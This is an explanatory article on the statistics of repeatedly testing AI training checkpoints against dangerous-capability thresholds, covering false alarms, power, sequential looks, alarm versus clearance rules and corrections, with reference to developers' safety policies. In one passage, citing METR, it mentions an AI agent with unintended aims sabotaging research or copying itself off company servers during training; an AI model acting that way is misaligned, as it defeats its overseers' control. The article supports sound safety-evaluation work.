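# Repeated AI capability tests during training: sequential statistics, false alarms and interim monitoring

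## Why many tests against one threshold produce false alarms

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes a long stretch of computation, and the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, along the way. Each checkpoint is a working model, so the developer can set it tasks and score its answers well before training ends. Developers do this partly to find out whether the model is acquiring dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The scores are noisy, and a developer who tests a dozen checkpoints against the same limit has a dozen chances of reaching a wrong conclusion. Statisticians have worked on this kind of problem since the 1940s, and clinical trials use many of their methods. Some of these methods carry over to model training quite well, but others assume that the thing being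 tested stays the same between tests, and a model in training changes.

### Checkpoints, evaluations and thresholds

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that measures what a model can do in some area. This is roughly the definition in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions or open-ended problems that another language model grades. The score depends on the model and also on how well evaluators bring out its abilities, since a poor prompt can hide an ability the model has. Bringing out those abilities is called elicitation, and evaluators do it with prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort.

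A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer has said that it needs stronger safeguards. Developers usually describe these levels in words. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. That description includes no score, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Someone has to turn the description into a number before statistics can help. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, developers may use the performance of human experts as the threshold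 score, or rely on specialists' judgement and add a safety margin. If the number is badly chosen, even careful testing will give a misleading result.

One reason to test an unfinished model is that a test just before release comes too late for several dangers, as METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). While the model is on the company's servers, thieves can steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and employees can misuse it. An AI agent with unintended aims could sabotage research or copy itself off the company's servers, possibly during training. METR also points out that a company can withdraw a product from the public, but a trained model remains worth stealing even if the company never trains it further.

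The Frontier Model Forum ties the timing of tests to the type of risk. Misuse by people with few resources mostly requires a widely available model, so tests for it can wait until closer to release. Autonomous action, deception, and abilities valuable to a sophisticated thief matter earlier. Early testing also gives a developer more time to plan safeguards.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, signatories also test repeatedly. They run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they may define by elapsed time or training compute. These need not meet the quality standards that the code sets for full evaluations, so the tests that a developer repeats most often may well be its noisiest.

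### One test of one checkpoint

Suppose a developer plans to test 12 checkpoints during training on a suite of 200 independent tasks in one dangerous domain. The developer considers a model to have crossed the capability threshold if its true success rate on such tasks is above 20%.

"True success rate" here means the model's accuracy across the wider population of questions similar to those in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this from accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions. The broader measure matters because an attacker who wants help from the model will bring their own problems, and the 200 tasks are useful only as a sample of what such people might ask.

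The test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim the analyst keeps unless the data are hard to reconcile with it. Here the null hypothesis is that the model's true success rate is 20% or lower. This is an alarm rule because training continues unless the evidence shows that the model is above the threshold.

A model with a true rate of exactly 20% will seldom solve exactly 40 of the 200 tasks. Some suites happen to contain more tasks that suit it. Its answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so it may fail a task today that it would pass tomorrow. The standard error measures the typical size of the resulting discrepancy between the score and the true rate. For tasks with only a pass or a fail, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

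standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n ),

where s is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. At the threshold this comes to √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

The developer must also choose a significance level, which is the probability of a false alarm that it will accept on a single test when the model sits exactly at the threshold. The example uses 2.5%. The test is one-sided, because only a high score counts as evidence of a crossing. On a normal curve, 2.5% of results lie more than 1.96 standard errors above the centre, and 1.96 × 2.8 is about 5.5 points. The alarm therefore sounds above about 25.5%, which in practice means 52 or more successes out of 200. (An exact calculation puts the probability of 52 or more at about 2.4%, so the normal curve is a good enough guide.)

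A false alarm, or Type I error, is a score above the bound from a model that has not crossed the threshold. A missed crossing, or Type II error, is a score at or below the bound from a model that has crossed it. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size. This test's power is about 90% if the model's true success rate is 30%, but only about 40% if the rate is 25%, so at 25% a single test would miss the crossing more often than not. A score at or below the bound is therefore weak evidence that a model has not crossed the threshold when its true rate might be near 20%.

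Adding tasks increases the test's power, but slowly. With 200 tasks, the true rate has to reach about 28% before the test has 80% power. Miller finds that, under plausible assumptions, comparing two models on the same questions takes about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power. By the same reasoning, detecting that difference between one model and a fixed 20% threshold takes roughly 1,400 tasks. The number of tasks grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. The International Network therefore recommends a power analysis before an evaluation, and accepts that evaluators will have to trade power against cost.

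An easier but more limited remedy is to ask the model each question several times and average the results. This reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and more answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

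The false alarm rate in the example also depends on the tasks being independent. MGSM is a set of school mathematics problems, each given in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. Miller calculated a standard error for one model on MGSM as if all the questions were unrelated and got 0.86 points. Allowing for the groups of related questions raised it to 1.62. If hidden groups among the 200 tasks raised the standard error by the same proportion and the developer kept the bound at 25.5%, a single test of a model at the threshold would give a false alarm about 15% of the time instead of 2.5%.

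### Twelve tests

Now suppose that a model's true success rate is exactly 20% at each of K tests and that the chance errors in the different tests are independent of one another. Write a for the significance level. A single test stays quiet with probability 1 − a. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so all K tests stay quiet with probability (1 − a)^K. In every other case there is at least one alarm, and the probability of that is

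1 − (1 − a)^K.

With a false-alarm probability of a = 0.025 per test and K = 12 tests, the probability of no false alarms is 0.975^12 = 0.738. The probability of at least one is therefore about 26%, even if every test is run correctly.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests. It rises with the number of tests as follows.

| Independent tests at 2.5% each | Probability of at least one false alarm |
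|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 9.6% |
| 12 | 26% |
| 28 | 51% |
| 36 | 60% |

Thirty-six tests is a realistic number. The Frontier Model Forum lists three domains that developers typically assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and autonomous AI research. Running one test suite for each domain at each of twelve checkpoints makes 36 tests.

The 26% is a worst case in one respect, because it assumes a model whose true rate is exactly at the threshold for the whole run. A model with a true rate of 18% sets off the alarm on only about 0.3% of tests, or less than 4% of the time over twelve tests. Most models start a run well below any threshold worth worrying about, and the risk of a false alarm is concentrated in the few checkpoints where the true rate is close to 20% but hasn't passed it. The 26% also assumes that the tests are independent.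 A developer who gives every checkpoint the same 200 tasks breaks this assumption, because any luck in which tasks were chosen then affects every test.

Noise also inflates the estimate when evaluators cautiously take the highest score so far as the best evidence of what a model can do. If a model's true score stays at 20%, the highest of twelve independent scores will average about 24.6%. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of threshold monitoring that estimates danger as the most severe level any test has detected. It assumes that a test for a level of danger beyond the AI system's real ability always comes back negative. Under that assumption, the estimate can be too low or too late but never too high, so extra testing does no harm.

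For some evaluations, it is reasonable to treat one success as conclusive. A model that has broken into a realistic test network from start to finish, with no human help, has shown that it can. A success rate on 200 tasks is different, because a lucky run can push it over the threshold. A theory of detection that ignores false alarms will therefore make frequent testing look better than it is.

How much a 26% false alarm rate matters depends on what follows an alarm. If the response is a longer and better test of the same checkpoint, one unnecessary repeat in about every four runs may be acceptable. If the response is to halt an expensive training run, the same rate is a serious drawback, and staff who have sat through several false alarms may discount the real one. Raising the bound above 25.5% would make false alarms rarer, but it would also reduce the power of a test that already misses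 most models at 25%.

### Another look at one checkpoint, or a test of the next

The formula treats all repetition alike. In model training, repetition comes from two quite different activities, and they need different statistics.

A developer may test one checkpoint in batches, checking the score after 50, 100, 150 and 200 tasks, in the hope of reaching an answer early. A look is any analysis of the results that someone could act on. The checkpoint is a saved file that doesn't change between looks, so its true success rate stays fixed and each batch makes the estimate of it more precise. The developer is testing a single null hypothesis four times as data accumulate.

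The looks overlap, since half of the results in the final score were already in the score at 100 tasks. For batches of equal size, *Early Stopping*, a chapter of teaching notes on experiments, gives the correlation between the test statistics at look j and a later look k as √(j/k). The correlation between the looks at 100 and 200 tasks is √(2/4), or about 0.71. Because of this overlap, false alarms tend to occur together, and the formula for independent tests overstates the chance of at least one. For a model at the threshold, four looks, each at the 2.5% level, produce at least one false alarm about 6% of the time, against 9.6% for four independent tests.

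Six per cent is still more than twice what the developer meant to allow, and the rate keeps growing with the number of looks. *Early Stopping* illustrates this with simulated data on two groups that do not differ. It runs a significance test after every observation from the 20th to the 1,000th, and the p-value falls below the conventional 5% level several times. An experimenter who stopped the first time this happened would have announced an effect that did not exist. Anyone who keeps testing for long enough without a correction can get a significant result this way. A statistician can work out in advance how much stricter the threshold must be at each look, because the quantity under test is fixed and the correlations between looks follow from the batch sizes.

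Running more tasks on one checkpoint gives a more precise estimate of its success rate, but testing another checkpoint adds a new hypothesis, because training has changed the model in between. Each checkpoint has its own true success rate and its own null hypothesis, which may be false for the ninth checkpoint even though it was true for the third. In the same run, an alarm at checkpoint 7 can therefore be a mistake and an alarm at checkpoint 10 correct. Pooling scores across checkpoints can also hide how capable the current model is. If the true rate climbs evenly from 14% to 26% over twelve checkpoints, the pooled score will centre on the 20% threshold when the latest checkpoint is well past it.

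For the same reason, a test that raises no alarm on one snapshot does not show that later snapshots would raise none. Some developers are looking for ways to evaluate one snapshot thoroughly and then use automated measures to confirm that later versions have stayed close to it. The Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable, and that developers make conservative estimates of how much capabilities may change between later snapshots.

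The true rate also does not climb smoothly. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) scored the last 30 checkpoints of language models with about a billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. Accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points. They used the same questions for every checkpoint, so the choice of questions cannot explain the variation. A developer with only 200 tasks would hardly notice it, because it is small next to a standard error of 2.8 points. It matters more on a large suite, where the standard error is small.

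On some tests, the variation between checkpoints outweighs everything else. *Olmo 3* (2025) scored the final 50 checkpoints of an earlier training run and dropped some benchmarks altogether. It dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between favouring the more common answer and favouring the rarer one.

These were general benchmarks, and scores on dangerous tasks may fluctuate by a different amount in a frontier model. But if a model's ability does fluctuate between checkpoints, an alarm can be correct even when the next test finds the model below the threshold. A model near 20% could rise above the threshold at one checkpoint, drop below it at the next and rise again later. An alarm at the first checkpoint would be correct, and anyone who stole that checkpoint would have a model above the threshold.

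## When developers test during training and how they combine the results

A developer's testing schedule affects how many chances it has to catch a checkpoint like that and how many it has to raise a false alarm. Developers mostly set their own schedules in published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early policies, under which developers typically test before deployment, during training and after deployment. "During training" can mean two tests or a hundred. The rules have changed a good deal since those early policies.

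### Testing by compute and by the calendar

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, committed it to evaluating a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of a later version, quotes this rule. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, three times the computation, used three times as efficiently, makes a ninefold increase. Anthropic measured the fourfold increase from its most recently tested model, according to *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*.

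Testing at fixed multiples of compute means few tests per run. If a run ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last tested model, the fourfold rule requires two tests, at 4 and 16 times that compute. The rule also spaces tests unevenly in time. If the computers work at a steady pace and the algorithms stay the same, the last fourfold increase takes up three quarters of the run. In a four-month run, three months pass between the last mid-training test and the final one, and the model is most capable during those three months.

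Anthropic originally wanted its evaluations to include a safety buffer, so that a model that passed would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the capability threshold. The next test, at four times, would come before that point, but the buffer works only if that test gives the right result. Suppose a model correctly passes one test by a narrow margin. By the next test, it has four times the effective compute and should set off the alarm. If the test misses it, the following one comes at sixteen times, well after the model crossed the threshold at about six. Testing at every doubling would give two chances to catch the model before it reached the threshold, at two times and at four times. With 80% power at each test and independent errors, the probability of missing both would be 4%, compared with 20% for a single test. Testing twice as often would also double the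 number of opportunities for a false alarm.

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time interval from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over better methods. Anthropic also admitted that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, with the extra days used to improve elicitation. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes the new rule as weaker, objects to the word "routinely", and favors a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

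There is a good statistical case for Anthropic's choice to run fewer, more careful tests. Repeating a test averages out luck, but it doesn't correct for a poor prompt, which lowers the score every time. Ten rushed tests can all miss an ability that one careful test would find. With fewer tests, however, a model can change more between one test and the next.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision because it did not think the science of evaluations was mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. One set of its evaluations had never been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time, since capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It now seems less sure of that, as its *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, which would limit its analysis of misaligned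 AI. If they do, a model could go from clearly below a threshold to clearly above it between two tests, and no reanalysis of the earlier test would reveal this.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has no compute trigger. Instead, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood no more than 30 days earlier. The reports cover all its public models, but cover an internal model only if it could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in an earlier report. When Anthropic determines that it is using such a model internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Because the 30 days start with Anthropic's own determination, the deadline does not apply if its tests do not detect the model's abilities.

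### Triggers that depend on the model

Signatories to the European Commission's code choose their own trigger points for the lighter evaluations under Measure 1.2, and Measure 1.1 requires them to describe and justify the choice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example for an imaginary developer, which runs lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute and after each phase of post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as intended. It also tests before new teams get access to the model, before the model gets new tools or runs significant internal operations, and when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks. METR leaves a blank for the developer's justification.

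A developer can work out before a run starts how many times compute will double, but not how many times a benchmark score will jump, and a few scores that are high by chance will trigger extra tests. The simplest corrections divide the permitted error among a known number of tests, so they can't be used when score jumps trigger tests. The code's provisions on trigger points set neither a number of tests nor an error rate, so a developer that wanted a correction would have to choose both.

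Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also combines light and full testing. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. After later post-training runs, it examines various checkpoints for meaningful gains, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It may add lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It does another full assessment only if it believes the gains could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

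Google runs full assessments only occasionally, so it sets an alert threshold slightly below each capability threshold. An alert means that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. Google may base these thresholds on expert judgement as well as scores, but an example using only scores shows the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. With 200 tasks, a 20% capability threshold and an alert at any score above 15%, a model with a true success rate of 20% would set off the alert about 96% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 12% would set it off about 8% of the time. If that model stayed at 12% over twelve independent tests, the probability of at least one alert would be nearly two thirds.

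A developer can therefore tolerate many unnecessary alerts if responding to them takes little effort. Google first assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold and draws up a plan, which will usually include stronger safeguards. But if it finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the threshold, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when the assessment has produced new evidence, such as results on new tasks. A developer that raised the alert threshold after every unwelcome alert would gradually lose its early warning. Google's framework does not limit such changes by specifying an error rate, a number of looks at the results or a correction for repeated tests.

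OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also has two stages. Automated evaluations come first, and OpenAI decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Deeper investigation, such as testing by outside experts, can then confirm or overturn the result. Requiring both stages to agree makes false alarms rarer but reduces statistical power. If each stage independently detects 90% of crossings, both will detect only 81%.

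Staff may also see test results outside formally triggered evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum describes live dashboards on which developers can follow automated test results as a model trains. Each reading of a dashboard can count as a look, even if nobody records it. A developer that plans four evaluations in a run might look at the scores hundreds of times. It could leave these readings out of the formal count if it used them only to decide whether to run a separate test on fresh tasks.

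The Forum also reports that models are hard to assess mid-training. Before post-training, a model may be poor at following instructions or using tools, so a low score can reflect weak elicitation more than weak ability. Evaluators can fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint first, but then the result depends on how well they fine-tune it. If they put more work into later checkpoints than early ones, the scores will rise even if the model's ability does not.

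### From many scores to one decision

A developer that has tested several checkpoints has to decide which scores count. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company tested several safety-trained snapshots of each model, several "helpful-only" snapshots without safeguards, and the final release candidates. It generally repeated every evaluation on every snapshot, where possible both with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. Some snapshots did better on weapons evaluations and others on cyber or autonomy. To be cautious, Anthropic compiled every snapshot's scores into a report for the chief executive, the board and others overseeing the decision.

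Anthropic does not give the number of snapshots in its description of this process, but two of each kind and one release candidate, each tested in two modes, would already produce ten results per evaluation for each model. If each result had an independent 2.5% chance of being a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 22%. This figure is only a rough guide because the snapshots are tested on the same questions, but the highest score will still tend to overstate the model's ability.

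Developers still have good reasons to report every score. Someone could steal an earlier snapshot, and that snapshot may show an ability that the final model's refusals conceal. Decision-makers who see all the scores can also check whether a high one fits a rising trend or stands alone. Anthropic based its final determination on the release candidates and the trends during training, not simply on the highest score.

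The "Iterative model evaluations" section of the 2026 Claude Mythos Preview card describes a similar process. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots and bases its decision on the release candidate and the training trends, but its published results come from the final snapshot unless it states otherwise. Early signs of strong abilities in Mythos Preview also led Anthropic to add a new 24-hour alignment review before it deployed an early version widely inside the company.

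Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, describes snapshots and trends in much the same way. Refusals lowered the scores on several biological tests, so Anthropic took some results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Participants in the human-run exercises also generally used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic considered representative. According to the Frontier Model Forum, methods for confirming that later snapshots are similar are not yet reliable, so applying these results to later snapshots depends heavily on Anthropic's judgement.

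In the September card, Anthropic also uses a pass mark of 0.80 for two long virology tasks and treats any higher score as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Noise can easily trigger a rule that compares the raw score with the pass mark and allows no margin. In the 200-task example, a model whose true rate is exactly 20% would score above 20% about 46% of the time, and would almost certainly do so at least once in twelve independent tests.

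Another of Anthropic's rules is much harder to trigger. It applies to a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble into dangerous viruses and get past DNA manufacturers' screening. To reach even the lower of the test's two levels of concern, a model must meet all five grading criteria for all ten viruses, using at least one method. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each virus would succeed on all ten only about 60% of the time. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one virus. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work biologically.

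Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective evaluations that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied more on trends in performance, which it calls "highly noisy and backward-looking", and on reports from employees who had used the model. These reports may reveal weaknesses that benchmarks miss, but nobody knows how often they would lead Anthropic to a wrong conclusion.

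In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, although no model had crossed it in a test. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two judgments can both be true, since the first was about one model and the second was about the direction of research. Corrections for repeated checkpoint tests would not apply to a forecast of this kind.

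Anthropic's current policy doesn't specify a permitted error rate, a number of looks at the data or a correction for repeated tests. Its evaluators would find it hard to set an error rate for the whole process, because an error rate describes a procedure fixed in advance, and Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024. It argued that they could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are fair objections to letting a single fixed test decide everything, but weaker ones to fixing a plan for the routine tests and leaving the final decision to judgement.

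Anthropic and Google also differ in how they treat a doubtful result. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Its policy at the time required a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. Under Google's framework, a model poses an acceptable risk if the assessment indicates that it has not reached any of the listed capability levels. This judgment depends heavily on what counts as an indication. In the 200-task example, a developer that accepted the absence of an alarm as sufficient would usually let through a model with a true rate of 25%, unless an earlier alert had prompted a closer look.

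## Choosing which error to limit: false alarms or missed crossings

A developer that accepts the absence of an alarm as sufficient assumes that a model is below the threshold until a test shows otherwise. Under this alarm rule, the null hypothesis is that the model is at or below the threshold. Anthropic's old requirement for a positive case reversed this assumption. Under a clearance rule of that kind, the null hypothesis is that the model is at or above the threshold, and training continues only if the evidence shows that it is below.

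A significance level limits only the chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis. Under an alarm rule that mistake is a false alarm, and under a clearance rule it is a missed crossing. The choice of rule therefore determines which error the developer limits to 2.5%, and that same error becomes more likely if the developer tests repeatedly without correction.

### Both rules on the same 200 tasks

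In the 200-task example, the alarm sounds when the score exceeds about 25.5%, which is 5.5 points above the 20% threshold. A clearance rule with the same 2.5% significance level uses the same margin below the threshold, so the developer clears a checkpoint only if it scores below about 14.5% (28 successes or fewer).

Scores between 14.5% and 25.5% are inconclusive. After such a score, training continues under the alarm rule and stops under the clearance rule. The table gives the approximate chance that a single test stops training, calculated from the normal curve.

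| True success rate | Alarm rule stops training | Clearance rule stops training |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | almost never | 14% |
| 15% | almost never | 58% |
| 18% | 0.3% | 90% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 28% | 78% | almost always |

The alarm rule rarely stops a safe model, but it misses about a fifth of models at 28%. The clearance rule stops nearly all models at 28%, but it also stops most models at 15%, five points below the threshold.

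Repeating the alarm test raises the chance of a false alarm, up to 26% over twelve independent tests of a model at the threshold. The clearance rule needs no correction for repeated testing if a failed clearance ends the run. Suppose a model first reaches the threshold at checkpoint 8. The seven earlier checkpoints were safe, so clearing them was not an error, and the chance of wrongly clearing checkpoint 8 is at most 2.5%. If checkpoint 8 isn't cleared, training stops and no later checkpoint can be wrongly cleared. The chance of any wrong clearance in the entire run is therefore also at most 2.5%.

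However, needless stops become more likely as tests are repeated. A model with a true rate of 12% passes one clearance about 86% of the time, so it has about an 84% chance of failing at least one of twelve independent tests. (The normal approximation slightly understates this chance. With a strict limit of 28 successes, it is about 88%.) A developer can reduce needless stops by using more tasks. With about 380 per checkpoint instead of 200, the same model would pass all twelve clearances about 90% of the time.

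The chance of at least one wrong clearance does grow if testing continues after a failure. A developer might respond to a failed clearance by adding safeguards, resume training, and drop the safeguards when a later checkpoint passes. Each unsafe checkpoint could then be cleared by mistake. With six checkpoints exactly at the threshold and independent tests, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 14%. Retesting one such checkpoint until it passes also raises the chance of a wrong clearance, to about 7% with three attempts. The 2.5% limit still applies to each test, but a developer that wants to limit the error over the whole run has to correct for the number of tests.

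Groundwater regulators use both rules, one after the other. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Unified Guidance* (2009) for monitoring waste sites, inspectors presume that the water meets a standard until samples show otherwise. Once they have confirmed contamination, they presume that the water is contaminated until samples show that it is clean. EPA justifies the initial presumption partly on the grounds that cleaning up groundwater is expensive and difficult.

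A developer could copy this by using an alarm rule until a model sets off a confirmed alert and a clearance rule after that. Clean-up lowers contamination, but training usually makes a model more capable, so a model that has come under the clearance rule may never pass it.

When looking for contamination, EPA also suggests choosing the power first and letting the false alarm rate rise, to a reasonable maximum of 20%. The usual practice is to choose a low false alarm rate and accept whatever power results. In the 200-task example, a developer that wanted 80% power to detect a true rate of 25% would have to accept a false alarm rate of almost exactly 20%. Over twelve independent tests, a model at the threshold would then set off at least one false alarm about 93% of the time. A developer could accept that only if an alarm led to a retest rather than a halt.

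### Proving that a capability is absent

Clearing a model is often harder than a 20% threshold suggests. For some dangers, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may already be too capable, because an attacker can keep trying. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a test in which a developer sets a threshold rate p₀, runs n independent trials, and concludes that the model's success rate is below p₀ only if the number of successes is low enough. They derive exact tests and power curves, as well as a sequential test that can save trials. When they applied these tools to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities came from tests too small to support the accompanying policy claims.

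The case of no successes at all shows why small tests fall short. If a model's true success rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all fail is

(1 − p)^n.

To test whether the rate is at least p₀, the analyst puts p₀ into this formula. The result is the p-value, the probability that a model with a rate of exactly p₀ would fail n times in a row. Solving the formula for the rate gives the highest rate compatible with n straight failures, which *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, a 2026 statistics paper, writes as 1 − a^(1/n).

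With 200 straight failures and a significance level of 2.5%, that paper's formula gives an upper limit of 1.8%. This rules out a 2% success rate but not a 1% rate, since a model with a 1% rate would fail all 200 tasks about 13% of the time. Clearing a model against a 1% threshold takes 368 straight failures, so a developer with only 200 tasks could not clear even a model that fails every one.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to red-team suites, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful output. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used suite. Testers would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, compared with 299 if the true rate were one in a hundred. If a model gives no harmful responses on AdvBench,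 testers can still conclude with 95% confidence that its rate on such prompts is below about 0.57%. Kaur recommends publishing that limit instead of just reporting that testers saw no harmful outputs.

Kaur also calculated the power of eight suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% between two models. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. These percentages depend on an assumed harm rate, and the suites measure different things (XSTest's prompts are harmless and check whether a model refuses too much), so the percentages reflect sample size more than the quality of any suite. They do show that detecting a difference between two models is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. A developer that applies an old result to a new snapshot, on the grounds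 that the two are equally capable, is relying on this harder comparison.

Requiring a perfect record also fails many safe models. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives the probability that a safe model with true rate p passes n trials as (1 − p)^n. With 368 trials and a 1% threshold, a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes about 69% of the time, and one at 0.5% only about 16%. Running more trials and allowing a few successes is usually better. In the 20% example, 17 straight failures would clear a model, but a model with a true rate of 12% would do this only 11% of the time. With 200 tasks and 28 permitted successes, the same model passes more than 80% of the time.

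These guarantees cover only bad luck in sampling. A successful test shows that a model can do at least that much, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators used a poor prompt. Suppose a model would solve 22% of the tasks with good elicitation but solves 12% with the evaluators' prompts. The model is above the threshold, but the clearance rule will pass it about 86% of the time instead of about 0.5%. Weak elicitation can also make an alarm rule miss crossings, but it never causes a false alarm. Kaur suggests a positive control, in which evaluators run the same procedure on a model known to have the ability and record how often the procedure finds it.

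### Corrections and what they cost

A developer that uses an alarm rule, or that keeps testing after failed clearances, may want to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false rejection in the set of tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted error by the number of tests. It works even if the tests are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the example of a 10% chance of rain today and a 10% chance tomorrow, which together make a chance of nearly 20% that it rains on at least one of the two days.

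Dividing a total false-alarm probability of 2.5% equally among twelve tests allows about 0.21% per test. This raises the alarm bound from 25.5% to about 28.1% and reduces the power to detect a true rate of 28% from about 78% to 49%. Restoring 78% power would require about 350 tasks per checkpoint. With exact counts, keeping each test strictly within its allowance means requiring 58 successes for an alarm, which reduces power from about 76% to 40%.

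Part of this loss is delay, because a model that stays at 28% will be tested again at the next checkpoint. If each test uses new tasks, the first alarm comes after about two tests on average with the correction and 1.3 without it. In a four-month run with twelve evenly spaced tests, that difference is about a week. But if the correction causes a miss at the last checkpoint, there is no later test to catch it.

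Using the Šidák correction, which is exact for independent tests, would leave the power in the checkpoint example practically unchanged, because it would allow 0.211% per test instead of 0.208%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends this correction for sets of confidence intervals based on fewer than 100 items.

The Simes correction can raise an alarm on several moderately strong results when Bonferroni would not. The analyst orders the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with a/m, the next with 2a/m, and so on up to a, the total false-alarm rate allowed. If any p-value is at or below its limit, the analyst concludes that at least one of the m null hypotheses is false. Suppose tests in three domains give p-values of 0.011, 0.014 and 0.6, and a is 2.5%. Bonferroni requires a p-value of about 0.0083 or less, so it raises no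 alarm. Under Simes, 0.014 is below its limit of 0.0167, so the developer can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold in at least one domain, but not which one.

That conclusion is useful for an alarm, which may call for action whichever domain is responsible, but it is of little use for clearance. To clear a model, the developer needs to know that it is below the threshold in every domain, and the same calculation would show only that it is below in at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer both corrections for claims about several capabilities, but only Bonferroni supports a separate claim about each.

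Researchers who test thousands of hypotheses often limit the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among their reported findings. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, uses the same rising limits as Simes and rejects every hypothesis up to the largest p-value that meets its limit. In the three-domain example, it would report crossings in both domains with low p-values. The method is valid when the tests are independent or positively related, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice.

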